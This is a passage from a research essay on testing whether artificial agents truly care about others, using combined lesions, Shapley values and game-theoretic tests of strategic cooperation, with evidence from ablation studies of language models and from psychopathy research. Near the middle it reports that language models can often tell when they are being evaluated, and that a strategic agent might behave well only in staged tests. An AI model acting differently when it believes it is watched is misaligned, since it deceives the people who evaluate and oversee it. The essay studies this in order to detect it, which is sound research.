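Another way to save work is to predict the results of untested combinations. Kaufman and colleagues reanalysed experiments in which biologists had used a laser to destroy pairs of sensory neurons in the worm *C. elegans* and measured how well it moved towards chemicals. The eight pairs studied give 256 possible combinations, of which the biologists had tested 31. A statistical model trained on those 31 predicted the rest. When tested on combinations left out of its training, it explained 65% to 80% of the variation, depending on the chemical.

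One pair of neurons, ASE, contributed most to finding each of the four chemicals analysed. Another pair, ASH, had a negative contribution, so on average the worms found the chemical more successfully without it. Later research linked ASH to avoiding toxic chemicals, which would explain why it interfered.

For a social circuit, the choice of training lesions limits how accurate such predictions can be. Training a model on the three single lesions in the example would give it no evidence that removing A and B together stops the helping.

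### When a second lesion restores the behaviour

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, tested the method on a network of 19 neurons that played the arcade game Space Invaders. They produced the network with an evolutionary algorithm and could inspect every connection. It scored 337 points on average, well above the 148 for random play but far below the 1,652 for a human.

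They first removed neurons and connections one at a time. The most damaging single lesion cut a connection from neuron 0 to itself. Yet removing neuron 0 and all eleven of its connections did almost no harm.

Neuron 0 was the output for "no action". Another neuron excited it, and its connection to itself inhibited it. Without its connection to itself, neuron 0 became overactive and the player froze. When Fakhar and Hilgetag also cut the exciting input, the player recovered. Neurologists call this a paradoxical lesion effect, first described in cats, in which a second injury reverses the deficit from the first.

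The exciting input had seemed unimportant in single lesions because the brake normally cancelled it. But its Shapley value was strongly negative, because it did harm in every combination where the brake was missing. The brake had a high positive value.

Fakhar and Hilgetag also measured how much each single lesion changed the correlations between neurons' activity. Lesions that changed the correlations more also lowered the score more. Both measures came from the same single lesions and did not detect the same interaction, so their agreement was weaker support for the single-lesion ranking than it seemed.

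The Shapley ranking placed neuron 0 first, although the intact player could lose that neuron without harm. An engineer who protected neurons in order of their Shapley values would therefore start with neuron 0.

Something similar could happen in a social agent. Suppose one routine makes the agent flee from anyone in distress, and another suppresses this routine when the person is a friend. Removing the suppressor would stop the agent from helping its friends, so an experimenter might mistake the suppressor for the source of compassion. Removing both routines would restore the helping, which would show that the suppressor only kept the agent from fleeing.

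### Separate outputs and separate paths

The original method requires behaviour to be measured as a single number. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) extended it to outputs with many values, such as the pixels of a generated face, by calculating a part's contribution to each value separately. They call the resulting set of contributions a Shapley Mode.

This would help with the three-part circuit, because the roles of A and B depend on whether the friend is in view. The innate detectors cannot respond to a hidden friend, so helping one requires both B and C.

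| Situation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend in view | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Friend hidden | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average of the two | 1/12 | 1/3 | 7/12 |

Someone who saw only the last row could not tell that B has a substitute in one situation and none in the other.

Dixit and colleagues also looked for redundancy in Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with eight sub-networks, or "experts", in each of its 32 layers. Removing one expert in the first layer lowered average accuracy on their tasks by 16% from a baseline of 87.8%. Removing the other seven experts in that layer together made no significant difference. On a set of school mathematics problems, removing the 70 experts that contributed least to arithmetic lowered accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing a single high-scoring expert.

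The amount of backup can depend on how a network is trained. Dixit and colleagues removed the 40 most important of the 200 hidden neurons in a small network that recognised handwritten digits. Accuracy fell to chance if training had penalised large connection weights, but only to 50% without that penalty. An experimenter who finds no backups in a social agent should therefore retrain it without such a penalty and test again before attributing their absence to the circuit.

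Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, divide a network's output among paths, the chains of connections that lead from input to output. Their method changes the input gradually from a baseline to its actual value and adds up the effect that passes along each path, without removing anything.

One of their examples is a tiny network that computes *a* + *b* − *a* × *b*. If each input is either 0 or 1, the output is 1 whenever at least one input is on, which is the rule that joins the detectors and the presence predictor. Each input has a direct path that adds to the output and an indirect path that subtracts the overlap. With both inputs on, the paths have these effects:

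| Path | Effect of removing it alone | Effect of keeping it alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, direct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *a*, indirect | −1 | 0 | −1/2 |
| *b*, indirect | −1 | 0 | −1/2 |
| *b*, direct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The true output is 1, so only the Shapley values add up correctly. The contributions Liu and colleagues calculate match them here, but not in every network.

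In a larger network trained on handwritten digits, one neuron was active when the network saw a 3 but contributed almost nothing to the answer "3". Its effect spread along 16,384 paths, many of them strong, and the positive and negative ones nearly cancelled. An experimenter could use this method on the learned parts of a social agent to find neurons that seem to contribute little because their effects cancel, and include them in the combined lesions. The method applies to networks in which signals flow only forward, so an agent with an internal memory would need an adapted version.

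### A cheaper order of work

The full set of 5,120 runs for an eight-part circuit takes a lot of computation if the agent must relearn after every lesion. If learning stays frozen, the experimenter can train just twenty agents and apply each of the 256 lesions to copies of them, so that each of the 5,120 runs is only a short test.

When relearning is necessary, the experimenter can begin with the most informative lesions:

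1. Run the intact agent, the agent with an empty circuit, and the eight single lesions. These ten versions take 200 runs.
2. Remove at once all the parts that seemed harmless by themselves. If helping stops, some of them were backing each other up, and the experimenter can test the likely pairs, starting with parts that feed the same signal. With six pairs, this step takes 140 runs.
3. Sample ten random orders of all eight parts. They pass through at most 58 versions that the first step did not cover, which take up to 1,160 runs.

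This takes at most 1,500 runs, less than a third of the full set. Removing the group in the second step also detects when three parts can all replace one another. Pairwise lesions would miss this because one of the three always remains. Group removal can fail when two of the removed parts have opposite effects, as the brake and the exciting input did in the Space Invaders network.

Sampling alone is unreliable for finding backups. Part A gets credit in only one order out of six, so ten random orders have a 16% chance of never crediting it. With 25 orders the chance falls to 1%, but testing them could require running 143 of the 256 versions, and it may be simpler to run all 256.

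Pairs also need more repetitions than single lesions, because the effect of a single lesion is the difference between two measured averages, while the excess loss combines four. If the runs are independent and equally variable, measuring the excess loss with the same precision takes twice as many runs per condition.

Reading the code can reduce the number of runs further. If the parts are missing from the start, only 32 versions of the full nine-part circuit can differ, and testing those takes 640 runs.

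### Duplicates, alternatives and repair

Kaufman and colleagues list duplicates and alternative pathways among the reasons deleting a gene may have no visible effect. Duplicates are copies that do the same job in the same way. Biologists call it degeneracy when different parts can do the same job. Two identical face detectors would be duplicates. The innate detectors and the presence predictor are degenerate, because the detectors respond to shapes and movements while the predictor responds to learned concepts.

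Removing both parts stops the helping whether they are duplicates or degenerate, so the pairwise scores are the same. To tell the two cases apart, the experimenter has to repeat the single lesions in different situations. Two identical face detectors both fail if the friend wears a mask, but the presence predictor might still recognise the friend from a familiar coat. The predictor would fail with a stranger it had learned nothing about, whose face the innate detectors could pick up. A backup gives less protection when both parts are likely to fail together.

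Some compensation appears only after damage. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that removing a component of a language model often led later components to make up for part of the loss. They called this the hydra effect. The remaining components were responding to different input rather than relearning, since the model's weights did not change.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some of this apparent repair can come from counterweights, components that oppose another component even in the undamaged model. Suppose one component adds 3 points to the score of the right answer, and a counterweight reacts by subtracting 2. Removing the first component takes away its 3 points, but the counterweight then stops subtracting its 2, so the score falls by only 1. The 2-point difference looks like repair, even though no backup switched on.

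Real backup responses also seem to occur. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates released opposition from extra contributions from the remaining components, and from the effect of the model rescaling its signals. In GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, removing ten attention heads produced 0.97 units of repair in the answer's score, of which the remaining components supplied 0.51. When twenty or more heads were missing, the remaining components supplied at least twice as much as released opposition did.

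A vision model shows similar compensation. Kousar and Zia removed its blocks in pairs and groups, and compared the results with those of scrambled changes of the same size. The compensation depended on what the missing blocks had computed, and the size of the disturbance did not explain it.

In a social agent, the experimenter can tell these cases apart by recording every part before and after the lesion. In the table below, the agent still helps after losing part A, and part B might explain why.

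| What B is | B before the lesion | B after the lesion | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate of A | Active with A | Unchanged | A and B fail in the same situations |
| Degenerate alternative to A | Often active with A | Unchanged | A and B fail in different situations |
| Backup that responds to damage | Quiet | More active | Removing B first changes little |
| Counterweight to A | Opposes A | Less active | Removing B first increases helping |

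An agent can also compensate for a lesion by learning. If it loses its face detectors while learning is on, it may come to recognise its friends by voice. Freezing learning prevents this. An agent may also keep helping because helping benefits it. This backup lies outside the circuit and needs separate tests.

### The lesions of a microprocessor

Even a complete set of lesions can lead to a false account of what the parts do. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, showed this on a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer. Engineers understand this chip completely, so Jonas and Kording could check a lesion study's conclusions against how the chip actually works.

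"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" tests a simulated chip by removing each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checking whether it can still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any of the other 385 stopped one or two games, so a neuroscientist might have mistaken one of them for a transistor dedicated to Donkey Kong.

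Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, and the games happen to use different operations. A fourth game might depend on yet another set of transistors.

These lesions each removed a single transistor, so some of the 1,565 that seemed useless may have had backups. Combined lesions could have found those transistors, but would not have corrected the main error. A Shapley value would measure how much a transistor contributes to starting Donkey Kong, but would not reveal that it helps to add numbers. Fakhar and Hilgetag acknowledge that their method measures how much a part contributes without showing what it computes.

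By the same reasoning, a signal is not necessarily a "compassion signal" just because removing it stops the helping. The flag for another person, for example, also serves the drive to feel feared.

Jonas and Kording set aside what they knew about the chip and asked whether lesions could recover it. An experimenter who specified the circuit in advance is in a better position, because they already know what each signal computes and can use lesions to test whether helping depends on that signal as predicted. If removing the presence predictor stops the agent from helping hidden friends but not visible ones, the prediction has passed a test it could easily have failed.

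This is only a partial answer, because much of the agent is learned. The code specifies when the feeling predictor trains and where its output goes, but not which concepts it relies on. The rest of the network may also learn to use a signal in ways its designer didn't intend, such as treating the flag as a cue that food is near.

Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would reveal more if the chip performed a single operation, such as the same sum at every step. The equivalent for a social agent is to test each step of the circuit separately. The experimenter can show the agent a friend and record whether the flag comes on, then show it a smile and record the estimate of the friend's pleasure, and only then give it a chance to help. If a lesion stops the helping, these recordings show which step failed first.

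## Telling a caring agent from a strategic cooperator

Suppose two agents live side by side, and each sometimes finds food that the other needs. Intact agents share on 80% of occasions. An experimenter silences the signal for another's feelings, lets learning settle, and finds that the agents still share just as often. The signal may still be important. Without it, the agents may have stopped caring about each other and kept sharing only because a partner who eats today returns the favour tomorrow.

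Self-interest then works as a backup outside the circuit, so no combination of lesions to the circuit will reveal this backup. The experimenter records the part that caring depends on as unnecessary, and an engineer who reads the results might leave that part out. To avoid this mistake, the experimenter has to find situations in which a caring agent and a strategic cooperator would act differently.

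### How self-interest hides a lesion

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the agent's payoff first and its partner's second.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, a selfish agent earns more by defecting whatever its partner does. Repetition can change this. Let *p* be the chance that another round follows, and suppose the partner cooperates until the agent defects once, then defects forever. An agent that always cooperates can expect 3 + 3*p* + 3*p*² + …, which equals 3/(1 − *p*). An agent that always defects gets 5 at once and 1 in each later round. Cooperating pays at least as well when

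3/(1 − *p*) ≥ 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*)

This simplifies to *p* ≥ 0.5. At that value the game lasts only two rounds on average. Many simulations keep the same agents together for hundreds of steps, which gives a selfish agent ample reason to cooperate if its partner punishes defection.

Now suppose the agent cares about its partner and counts each point the partner receives as *w* points of its own. In a single round with a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*w* and defecting is worth 5, so the agent cooperates only if *w* is at least 2/3. An agent with *w* = 0.5 would give up one point to bring its partner three, so it cares, but it defects and fails the test.

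The same agent would cooperate with a defector. Cooperating with a defector lowers the agent's payoff by 1 point and raises its partner's by 4, while cooperating with a cooperator lowers the agent's payoff by 2 and raises its partner's by 3. If the agent doesn't know what its partner will do, it cooperates only when it thinks the chance that its partner will cooperate is below 2/3. A one-round prisoner's dilemma therefore measures the agent's expectations as well as how much it cares.

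Caring also lowers how likely another round must be for the agent to cooperate with the unforgiving partner. For an agent with *w* = 0.5, steady cooperation is worth 4.5 per round. If it defects, it gets 5 in that round, and the partner then defects forever. The agent's best reply is to cooperate, which is worth 2.5 per round because it counts half of the partner's 5. Steady cooperation is therefore at least as good as defecting when *p* ≥ 0.2. The next table compares this agent with a copy in which a lesion has reduced *w* to zero.

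| Chance of another round | Intact agent (*w* = 0.5) | Lesioned agent (*w* = 0) | Apparent effect of the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Defects | Defects | None |
| 0.3 | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperation stops |
| 0.9 | Cooperates | Cooperates | None |

An experimenter who tested the agent only in a one-off game and a long game would see no effect from the lesion in either, even though it had removed all of the agent's concern for its partner.

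These thresholds assume that the agent values later rounds as highly as the present one, but learning agents usually discount the future. If each round counts for 90% as much as the one before, the selfish agent needs *p* to be at least 0.56. The thresholds also depend on how the partner behaves. If the partner copies the agent's last move, the selfish agent can alternate between defecting and cooperating, and steady cooperation is its best policy only when *p* is at least 2/3.

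### A choice that measures caring

A one-off choice to help removes most of these complications. The agent can pay a cost *c* to give its partner a benefit *b*, the partner makes no choice, and the two never meet again. Helping is worth *wb* − *c* to the agent, so it helps when

*wb* > *c*

A selfish agent has *w* = 0 and doesn't help at any positive cost. A caring agent helps until the cost reaches *wb*, so dividing the cost at which it stops by the benefit *b* gives an estimate of *w*. With a benefit of 4, an agent with *w* = 0.5 stops when the cost reaches 2. If a lesion halves *w*, the agent stops at 1. Testing both agents only at a cost of 0.5 or only at a cost of 3 would miss this difference, because both help at 0.5 and neither helps at 3.

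The test should vary the benefit to the recipient as well as the cost to the giver, because some agents might enjoy the act of giving whatever it does for the recipient. If giving is worth a fixed 1.5 points to such an agent, it will stop giving when the cost reaches 1.5 points, however much the recipient gains.

| Benefit to the partner | Cost at which a caring agent stops (*w* = 0.5) | Cost at which an agent that enjoys giving stops | Highest cost a strategic cooperator pays |
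|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 1.5 | 0 |

At a benefit of 2, the agent that enjoys giving looks more caring than the caring agent. The difference between them becomes clear only as the benefit grows.

In the pseudocode for Byrnes's circuit, `sign * size` corresponds to *w*, and the benefit is the improvement in the partner's feelings as the agent perceives it. So *w* differs between partners, and might be 0.5 for a close friend, 0.1 for a friendly passer-by and −0.5 for an enemy. The same agent could care about its friends and treat everyone else strategically, so the experimenter has to estimate *w* separately for each kind of partner.

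### Taking away the selfish reasons to help

A strategic cooperator may have several reasons to help. Its partner might repay the favour or punish a refusal, and onlookers might treat it better afterwards. One reason can be enough to keep it helping when another is removed, just as one part of the circuit can make up for the loss of another. For example, a strategic cooperator hidden from onlookers will probably keep helping if its partner can still repay it. The experimenter should therefore remove the incentives one at a time and then all together.

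Suppose intact and lesioned agents both help on 80% of occasions when every incentive is present, but with no incentives the intact agents help on 60% and the lesioned agents on 5%. The lesion appears to have no effect under ordinary incentives, but it lowers helping by 55 percentage points when helping no longer serves the agent's own interests.

The table lists tests that can distinguish the motives. It also covers agents that help to gain approval, which need separate tests.

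| Test | Strategic cooperator | Approval seeker | Agent moved by sympathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No future rounds | Stops helping | Keeps helping if the partner will know | Keeps helping |
| No observer, and the partner never learns who helped | Stops helping | May keep helping | Keeps helping |
| Partner unable to repay or retaliate | Stops helping if nobody else will reward it | Keeps helping if the partner will be pleased with it | Keeps helping |
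| Rising cost in a one-off choice | Never pays | Stops at a cost that depends on the praise it expects | Stops at a cost that depends on the partner's benefit |
| Chance to find out what the partner needs | Looks if the answer could affect its own payoff | Looks for what would please or impress | Looks if it can help |
| No foresight | Stops helping | Keeps helping if approval is immediate | Keeps helping if relief is immediate |
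| Someone else relieves the partner | No social reward | No social reward | Social reward |

The agent can respond to the absence of future rounds only if it has learned to recognise a one-off encounter. An agent trained only in long relationships may help in a one-off encounter out of habit. The experimenter can prevent this by including one-off encounters throughout training and marking them with a coloured light. A strategic cooperator will then learn that helping never benefits it when the light is on.

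Cooperation may also fall near the end of a game when players know its length. In *Social cognition, behaviour and therapy adherence in frontal lobe epilepsy*, both patients and healthy people often cooperated more in the early rounds of a prisoner's dilemma than in later rounds, which fits an attempt to maximise profit. The patients were worse at working out what others were thinking but cooperated more than the healthy people, so a high cooperation score does not imply a better understanding of others.

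Testing with a partner that can't repay or retaliate creates a problem specific to Byrnes's circuit. In his account, arousal rises with the stakes of an encounter, so a helpless partner may produce less arousal than a powerful one. A caring agent would then have a lower *w* for the helpless partner and might refuse to help, just as a strategic cooperator would. The experimenter should record `size` with both partners. If it is lower with the helpless one, a better comparison is a partner that still matters to the agent for some other reason but can't respond to this particular act.

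An agent's search for information can show that it cares before it has a chance to help. Suppose the partner has an even chance of needing food, that food is worth 4 to a partner in need and nothing otherwise, and that delivering it reduces the agent's own reward by 0.8. An agent with *w* = 0.5 that can't check the partner's need expects a gain of 0.5 × 0.5 × 4 − 0.8 = 0.2 from delivering the food. If it can check first, it delivers only when the partner is in need, and expects 0.5 × (2 − 0.8) = 0.6. It should be willing to sacrifice up to 0.4 of reward to find out. A selfish agent should sacrifice nothing, unless the information is useful to it, for example because it helps predict whether the partner will live long enough to return the help.

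Failing to look is weaker evidence. The circuit responds to what the agent believes about its partner, so an agent can avoid the punishment by not finding out. Byrnes expects people to shut out another's distress more readily when it feels overwhelming. If he is right, an agent should look more often as `size` increases, then start to look away as it increases further. The experimenter should offer an easy way to help in this test, so that a caring agent has less reason to avoid bad news. A spiteful agent would look too, so the experimenter also has to check what the agent does with what it learns.

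Setting the agent's discount factor to zero removes its foresight, so it values only immediate reward. A strategic cooperator then loses its reason to help, because the benefits it gets from helping come later. A caring agent should keep helping if helping relieves the partner at once. This test works best when the agent relearns with the new setting, since values it learned earlier may already include future benefits.

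All of these tests depend on the agent not recognising them as tests. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading language models could tell evaluations from real use better than chance. A capable strategic cooperator might therefore recognise a staged encounter and behave well even with no apparent observer.

### Reading the reward signals

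In a simulation, the experimenter can also inspect the agent's internal rewards. The code computes social reward separately from food reward, so a log can record when each occurs and how large it is. After a lesion that removes caring but not cooperation, the experimenter can see immediately from the log that the partner's relief no longer produces any social reward, even though the agent helps as often as before.

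A caring agent is easiest to tell from a strategic cooperator when a third party helps the partner. The agent did nothing, so it can't expect repayment or praise. If the partner's relief still produces positive social reward in the agent, sympathy is probably the source. The experimenter should make sure that the partner's recovery doesn't benefit the agent in some other way, for instance by making the partner available to share food again.

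A log of reward is not always enough to identify an agent's motive. It records the innate drive rather than the learned desire, so after a lesion in an adult it may show no social reward even though the agent still wants to help. An agent may also receive social reward each time it helps and still have acted for repayment, because both motives favoured the same choice.

The experimenter can find out which motive decided the agent's choice by building the agent to choose by adding two value estimates, one learned from social reward and the other from everything else. If helping has a social value of 0.3 and a non-social value of −0.1, the agent would not have helped without the social value. If the non-social value is 0.5 instead, it would have helped anyway.

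The social estimate includes both approval and sympathy, so separating them requires a record of what the partner was thinking about when the reward arrived.

### When the agent wants approval

Approval Reward can make an agent helpful without making it care about others' welfare or calculate its own advantage. An agent that wants its friends' good opinion as an end in itself will help when helping pleases them. By the strict definition it is a strategic cooperator, because it helps in order to get something else it wants. But it behaves differently from an agent that helps for food or safety, and tests that detect a calculating agent may miss it.

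Byrnes thinks an ideal planner could get all the practical benefits of Approval Reward without having it, by acting as if it wanted approval only when doing so was useful. An agent with real Approval Reward keeps wanting approval even when approval has no practical use.

An agent that wants approval may want it even when nobody is there to give it. Thinking of a friend can be enough to switch on the flag, so imagining the friend's pleasure can produce a little real reward. Byrnes suggests that people do this perhaps thousands of times a day, and that we often call the result pride. Someone who picks up litter on an empty beach may be faintly imagining how a friend would react, and would then pass the no-observer test without necessarily caring about anyone who uses the beach.

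Knowing that nobody will find out does not immediately remove the effect of Approval Reward. Byrnes compares this to sitting on a sealed box that contains a large spider, where knowing that the spider can't escape does little to calm you. He is confident that Approval Reward discourages secret misconduct at least in the short term, but he thinks the influence may be very small. He also expects people to break norms when they are sure of getting away with it.

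How long imagined approval lasts in an artificial agent depends on how often the innate detectors override the presence predictor's false alarms. The feeling predictor won't end it, because it doesn't learn while the agent is thinking about someone else, so its false prediction that the imagined friend is pleased goes uncorrected. Changing the override rule may therefore change how the agent behaves in private.

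The best way to tell whether an agent helps for approval or out of sympathy is to change what its friends admire. The experimenter can raise one group of agents among friends who are pleased to see someone help a stranger, and another among friends who are indifferent to helping but pleased by neatly stacked blocks. Each agent then meets a stranger in need, with blocks nearby and nobody watching. Agents that want approval should help if they come from the first group and stack blocks if they come from the second, while agents moved by sympathy should help in both cases.

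A choice between getting credit and benefiting the partner more measures each motive. Suppose an agent can give its partner 3 points openly or 5 points anonymously, and gives up the same amount either way. If the agent has *w* = 0.5 and no interest in approval, it values the open gift at 1.5 and the anonymous gift at 2.5, so it gives anonymously. If the partner's approval adds 1.5, the open gift is worth 3 and the agent prefers it. We can measure how much the agent values approval by raising the anonymous gift until the agent switches, which here happens above 6 points. This estimate will be too low if the agent can imagine being admired for its anonymous generosity.

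Removing the presence predictor can also help tell a caring agent from a strategic cooperator. This lesion should prevent the agent from imagining the approval of absent friends, while the innate detectors still let it respond to a suffering stranger in view. If the agent stops helping in private, it was probably relying on its imagined audience. If it keeps helping, sympathy is the more likely motive, although the agent could still be imagining what the stranger would think of it.

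### Which removals should leave an uncaring cooperator

A strategic cooperator needs to predict its partner's behaviour and plan ahead. Byrnes's circuit supplies neither ability directly, so many lesions should remove caring and leave both abilities intact. The predictions below follow from the pseudocode and assume that the agent keeps learning in an environment where helping others benefits it.

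| Removal | Sympathy | Wish for approval | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence the signal for another's feelings | Gone | Gone | A capable strategic cooperator |
| Silence the friend/enemy parameter | Gone | Gone | The same |
| Remove the flag | Gone | Gone | The same, but other social drives that use the flag also disappear |
| Remove the feeling predictor | Gone | Gone | A strategic cooperator that may plan badly |
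| Let the feeling predictor learn at every moment | Fades | Fades | An agent that starts out caring and becomes strategic |
| Remove the presence predictor | Only for people in view | Only for people in view | An agent that cares face to face and calculates otherwise |
| Raise the threshold for distant voices and figures | Weaker | Mostly intact | An approval seeker |
| Reduce arousal | Weak | Weak | An agent that is almost entirely strategic |

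The fifth removal is especially easy to miss. The young agent helps because it cares, and learns by doing so that helping brings benefits. Those benefits may keep it helping as its concern fades, so its helping score might never fall even though its reason for helping has changed.

Researchers could also miss the effect of cutting the presence predictor if partners are always visible in the laboratory. The agent would pass a test of sympathy with partners in the room but behave selfishly towards anyone outside it.

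The last removal is close to Byrnes's explanation of sociopathy. He thinks the root cause is low bodily arousal. Arousal multiplies every reward from the circuit, so sociopaths would have little sympathy and little wish for approval, but normal hunger and most other normal drives. He uses this to explain why they appeal so readily for pity. Most people dislike being pitied because it lowers them in others' eyes, but a person without Approval Reward can use pity as a tool. This account assumes that arousal doesn't affect hunger, which is hard to reconcile with Byrnes's suspicion elsewhere that arousal magnifies all good and bad feelings.

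### Evidence from psychopathy

Research on psychopathy offers a rough check on these predictions. Psychopathy involves a lack of empathy, shallow emotions and callous treatment of others, often with impulsiveness. Its traits vary in degree across the population, so researchers can study them in students as well as prisoners.

People with psychopathic traits seem able to share another's feelings but less inclined to do so. A review, *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, describes a brain-imaging experiment by Meffert and colleagues on 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other people. They watched clips of hands touching in affectionate or painful ways, and later experienced similar touches themselves. When they just watched, the offenders showed less activity than the others in brain regions that respond to one's own experience. The difference shrank markedly when the researchers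 asked them to feel with the people in the clips.

The review calls the interpretation of this result somewhat speculative because it is based only on brain activity. Other work also supports the interpretation. *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites evidence that psychopathic people are worse at empathising automatically but can deliberately take another's perspective. *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* notes that most earlier studies only recorded people's reactions to pictures or clips, which shows how psychopathic people respond spontaneously rather than what they are capable of.

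Low arousal only loosely explains the result from Meffert and colleagues. In the pseudocode, arousal multiplies the reward after the agent has read its partner's feelings, so low arousal should leave that reading intact. Weaker spontaneous activity suggests a problem at an earlier step, such as the flag or the switch of attention. Low arousal might cause both problems if it also makes people less likely to attend to others. For an experimenter, an agent's ability to report its partner's feelings when rewarded for doing so is weak evidence that it cares, because a strategic cooperator has good reason to develop that ability.

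The evidence on cooperation is mixed. In *A Comparison of Professional Traders and Psychopaths*, Noll, Endrass and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment in which 24 psychopathic men from secure hospitals and 24 men from the general population played a prisoner's dilemma against a computer program. The program used tit-for-two-tats, a strategy that defects only after two defections in a row. The psychopathic men cooperated less than the other men but earned more.

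With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player can alternate between defecting and cooperating against this program without triggering retaliation, and earn 4 points per round instead of the 3 from always cooperating. A perfectly strategic player should therefore cooperate only half the time. We would expect low cooperation and high earnings from a strategic player against such a forgiving program, so the result is consistent with the idea that psychopathic people cooperate when it benefits them.

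Rilling, Glenn and colleagues (2007), in *Neural Correlates of Social Cooperation and Non-Cooperation as a Function of Psychopathy*, had thirty people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against human opponents. Those with higher psychopathy scores, especially men, defected more often and were less likely to keep cooperating. Sustained cooperation usually benefits players in a repeated game, so many of these defections may have been poor strategy.

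Gervais and colleagues (2013), in *The strategy of psychopathy*, proposed that milder psychopathic traits lead people to defect conditionally rather than always. They found that the core emotional traits of psychopathy predicted defection when people could expect to gain little from the relationship. This is how a strategic cooperator behaves, helping those who may be useful later and exploiting the rest.

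The most recent experiment found almost no difference in overall defection between students with high and low psychopathy scores. In *Propensity to Punish in High Psychopathy may Promote Cooperation*, Balbuena, Kolla and Logan (2026) recruited 31 male students with high scores and 29 with low scores, and had them play 40 rounds in pairs. The table shows how often they defected after each of their partner's moves.

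| | High psychopathy | Low psychopathy |
|---|---|---|
| Defected in the first round or after the partner cooperated | 42% | 45% |
| Defected after the partner defected | 78% | 68% |
| Average points won | 73.5 | 74.0 |

After adjustment for other factors, the odds of defection were 1.35 times as high in the high-scoring group (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 2.47). The study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The payoffs of 5, 2.5, 1 and 0 also made caring hard to detect. In a single round with a cooperator, a player would need *w* ≥ 1 to choose cooperation, which means valuing a near stranger's winnings at least as highly as their own. Each point was worth only one cent, so some players may have cared more about winning than about the money.

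Balbuena and colleagues also entered the students' defection rates into a simulation in which more successful strategies spread. When the third competitor was tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move, it eliminated both student groups' strategies every time. They then tried a less reliable version, which defected 15% of the times tit-for-tat would cooperate and left 15% of defections unpunished. Against this version, the high-psychopathy strategy won every time. A modest change in partners' reliability can therefore determine whether an uncaring strategy succeeds, so an experimenter should test lesioned agents with several kinds of partner.

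Psychopathic traits seem to go with less prosocial behaviour. *Social preferences and psychopathy in a sample of male prisoners* cites a meta-analysis that found psychopathy to be one of the strongest negative correlates of prosocial behaviour. *The effect of psychopathy on cooperative strategies in an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports mixed results, in which some studies found no increase in defection and others found an increase only in men. Cooperation is common even in prison. In *Psychopathy and Economic Behavior Among Prison Inmates*, inmates cooperated in 55% of their choices in a prisoner's dilemma, although Balbuena and colleagues report that the more psychopathic inmates cooperated less.

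Impulsiveness may partly explain why psychopathic people cooperate less. Suppose a selfish person has a 90% chance of another round but values each later round at half the one before. Multiplying these gives 0.45, just below the 0.5 needed for cooperation with an unforgiving partner. A patient person who was equally selfish would cooperate. Removing the signal for another's feelings from an artificial agent does not make it impatient, so a lack of caring may be harder to detect in lesioned agents than in psychopathic people.

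Bargaining games allow a more direct comparison of helping with and without a selfish reason. In the dictator game, one player divides some money and the other has to accept the division. In the ultimatum game, the other player can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. A strategic player should offer little in the first game and more in the second. *Selective Fair Behavior as a Function of Psychopathic Traits* found that people with stronger core psychopathic traits offered strangers less in both games. Earlier studies had found behaviour closer to the strategic pattern. The newer study used imaginary scenarios, so no real money was at stake.

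In *The psychopath's dilemma*, Curry, Chesters and Viding (2011) had pairs play prisoner's dilemmas and bargaining games only once, and found that the results depended on which psychopathic trait they examined. A single psychopathy score, like a single helping score, can reflect several causes.

### What psychopathic people enjoy

Byrnes's account predicts that psychopathic people should get little pleasure from approval. Foulkes, McCrory and colleagues tested something close to this in *Inverted Social Reward* (2014). They asked 505 adults online which kinds of social interaction they enjoyed, then repeated the questionnaire with 110 men. The table shows correlations with psychopathic traits, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.

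| What people enjoy | Total psychopathy, first sample | Total psychopathy, second sample | Manipulative traits, first sample | Manipulative traits, second sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating others cruelly | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Kind and fair interactions | −0.45 | −0.19 | −0.39 | −0.02 |
| Admiration | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

People's overall level of psychopathy had almost no relation to how much they enjoyed admiration, and manipulative people enjoyed it slightly more than others. The evidence about manipulative people is weak, because the relation in the first sample was no longer statistically significant once Foulkes and colleagues adjusted for age. But neither sample shows the clear reduction in enjoyment that Byrnes's account suggests.

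The men also pressed a key as quickly as they could to win points, which had no real value and were marked with either a pound sign or Facebook's "Like" symbol. More manipulative men responded faster for Likes relative to pounds, with correlations of about 0.3 when a reward was likely or certain. Speed in either task alone was not reliably related to psychopathy.

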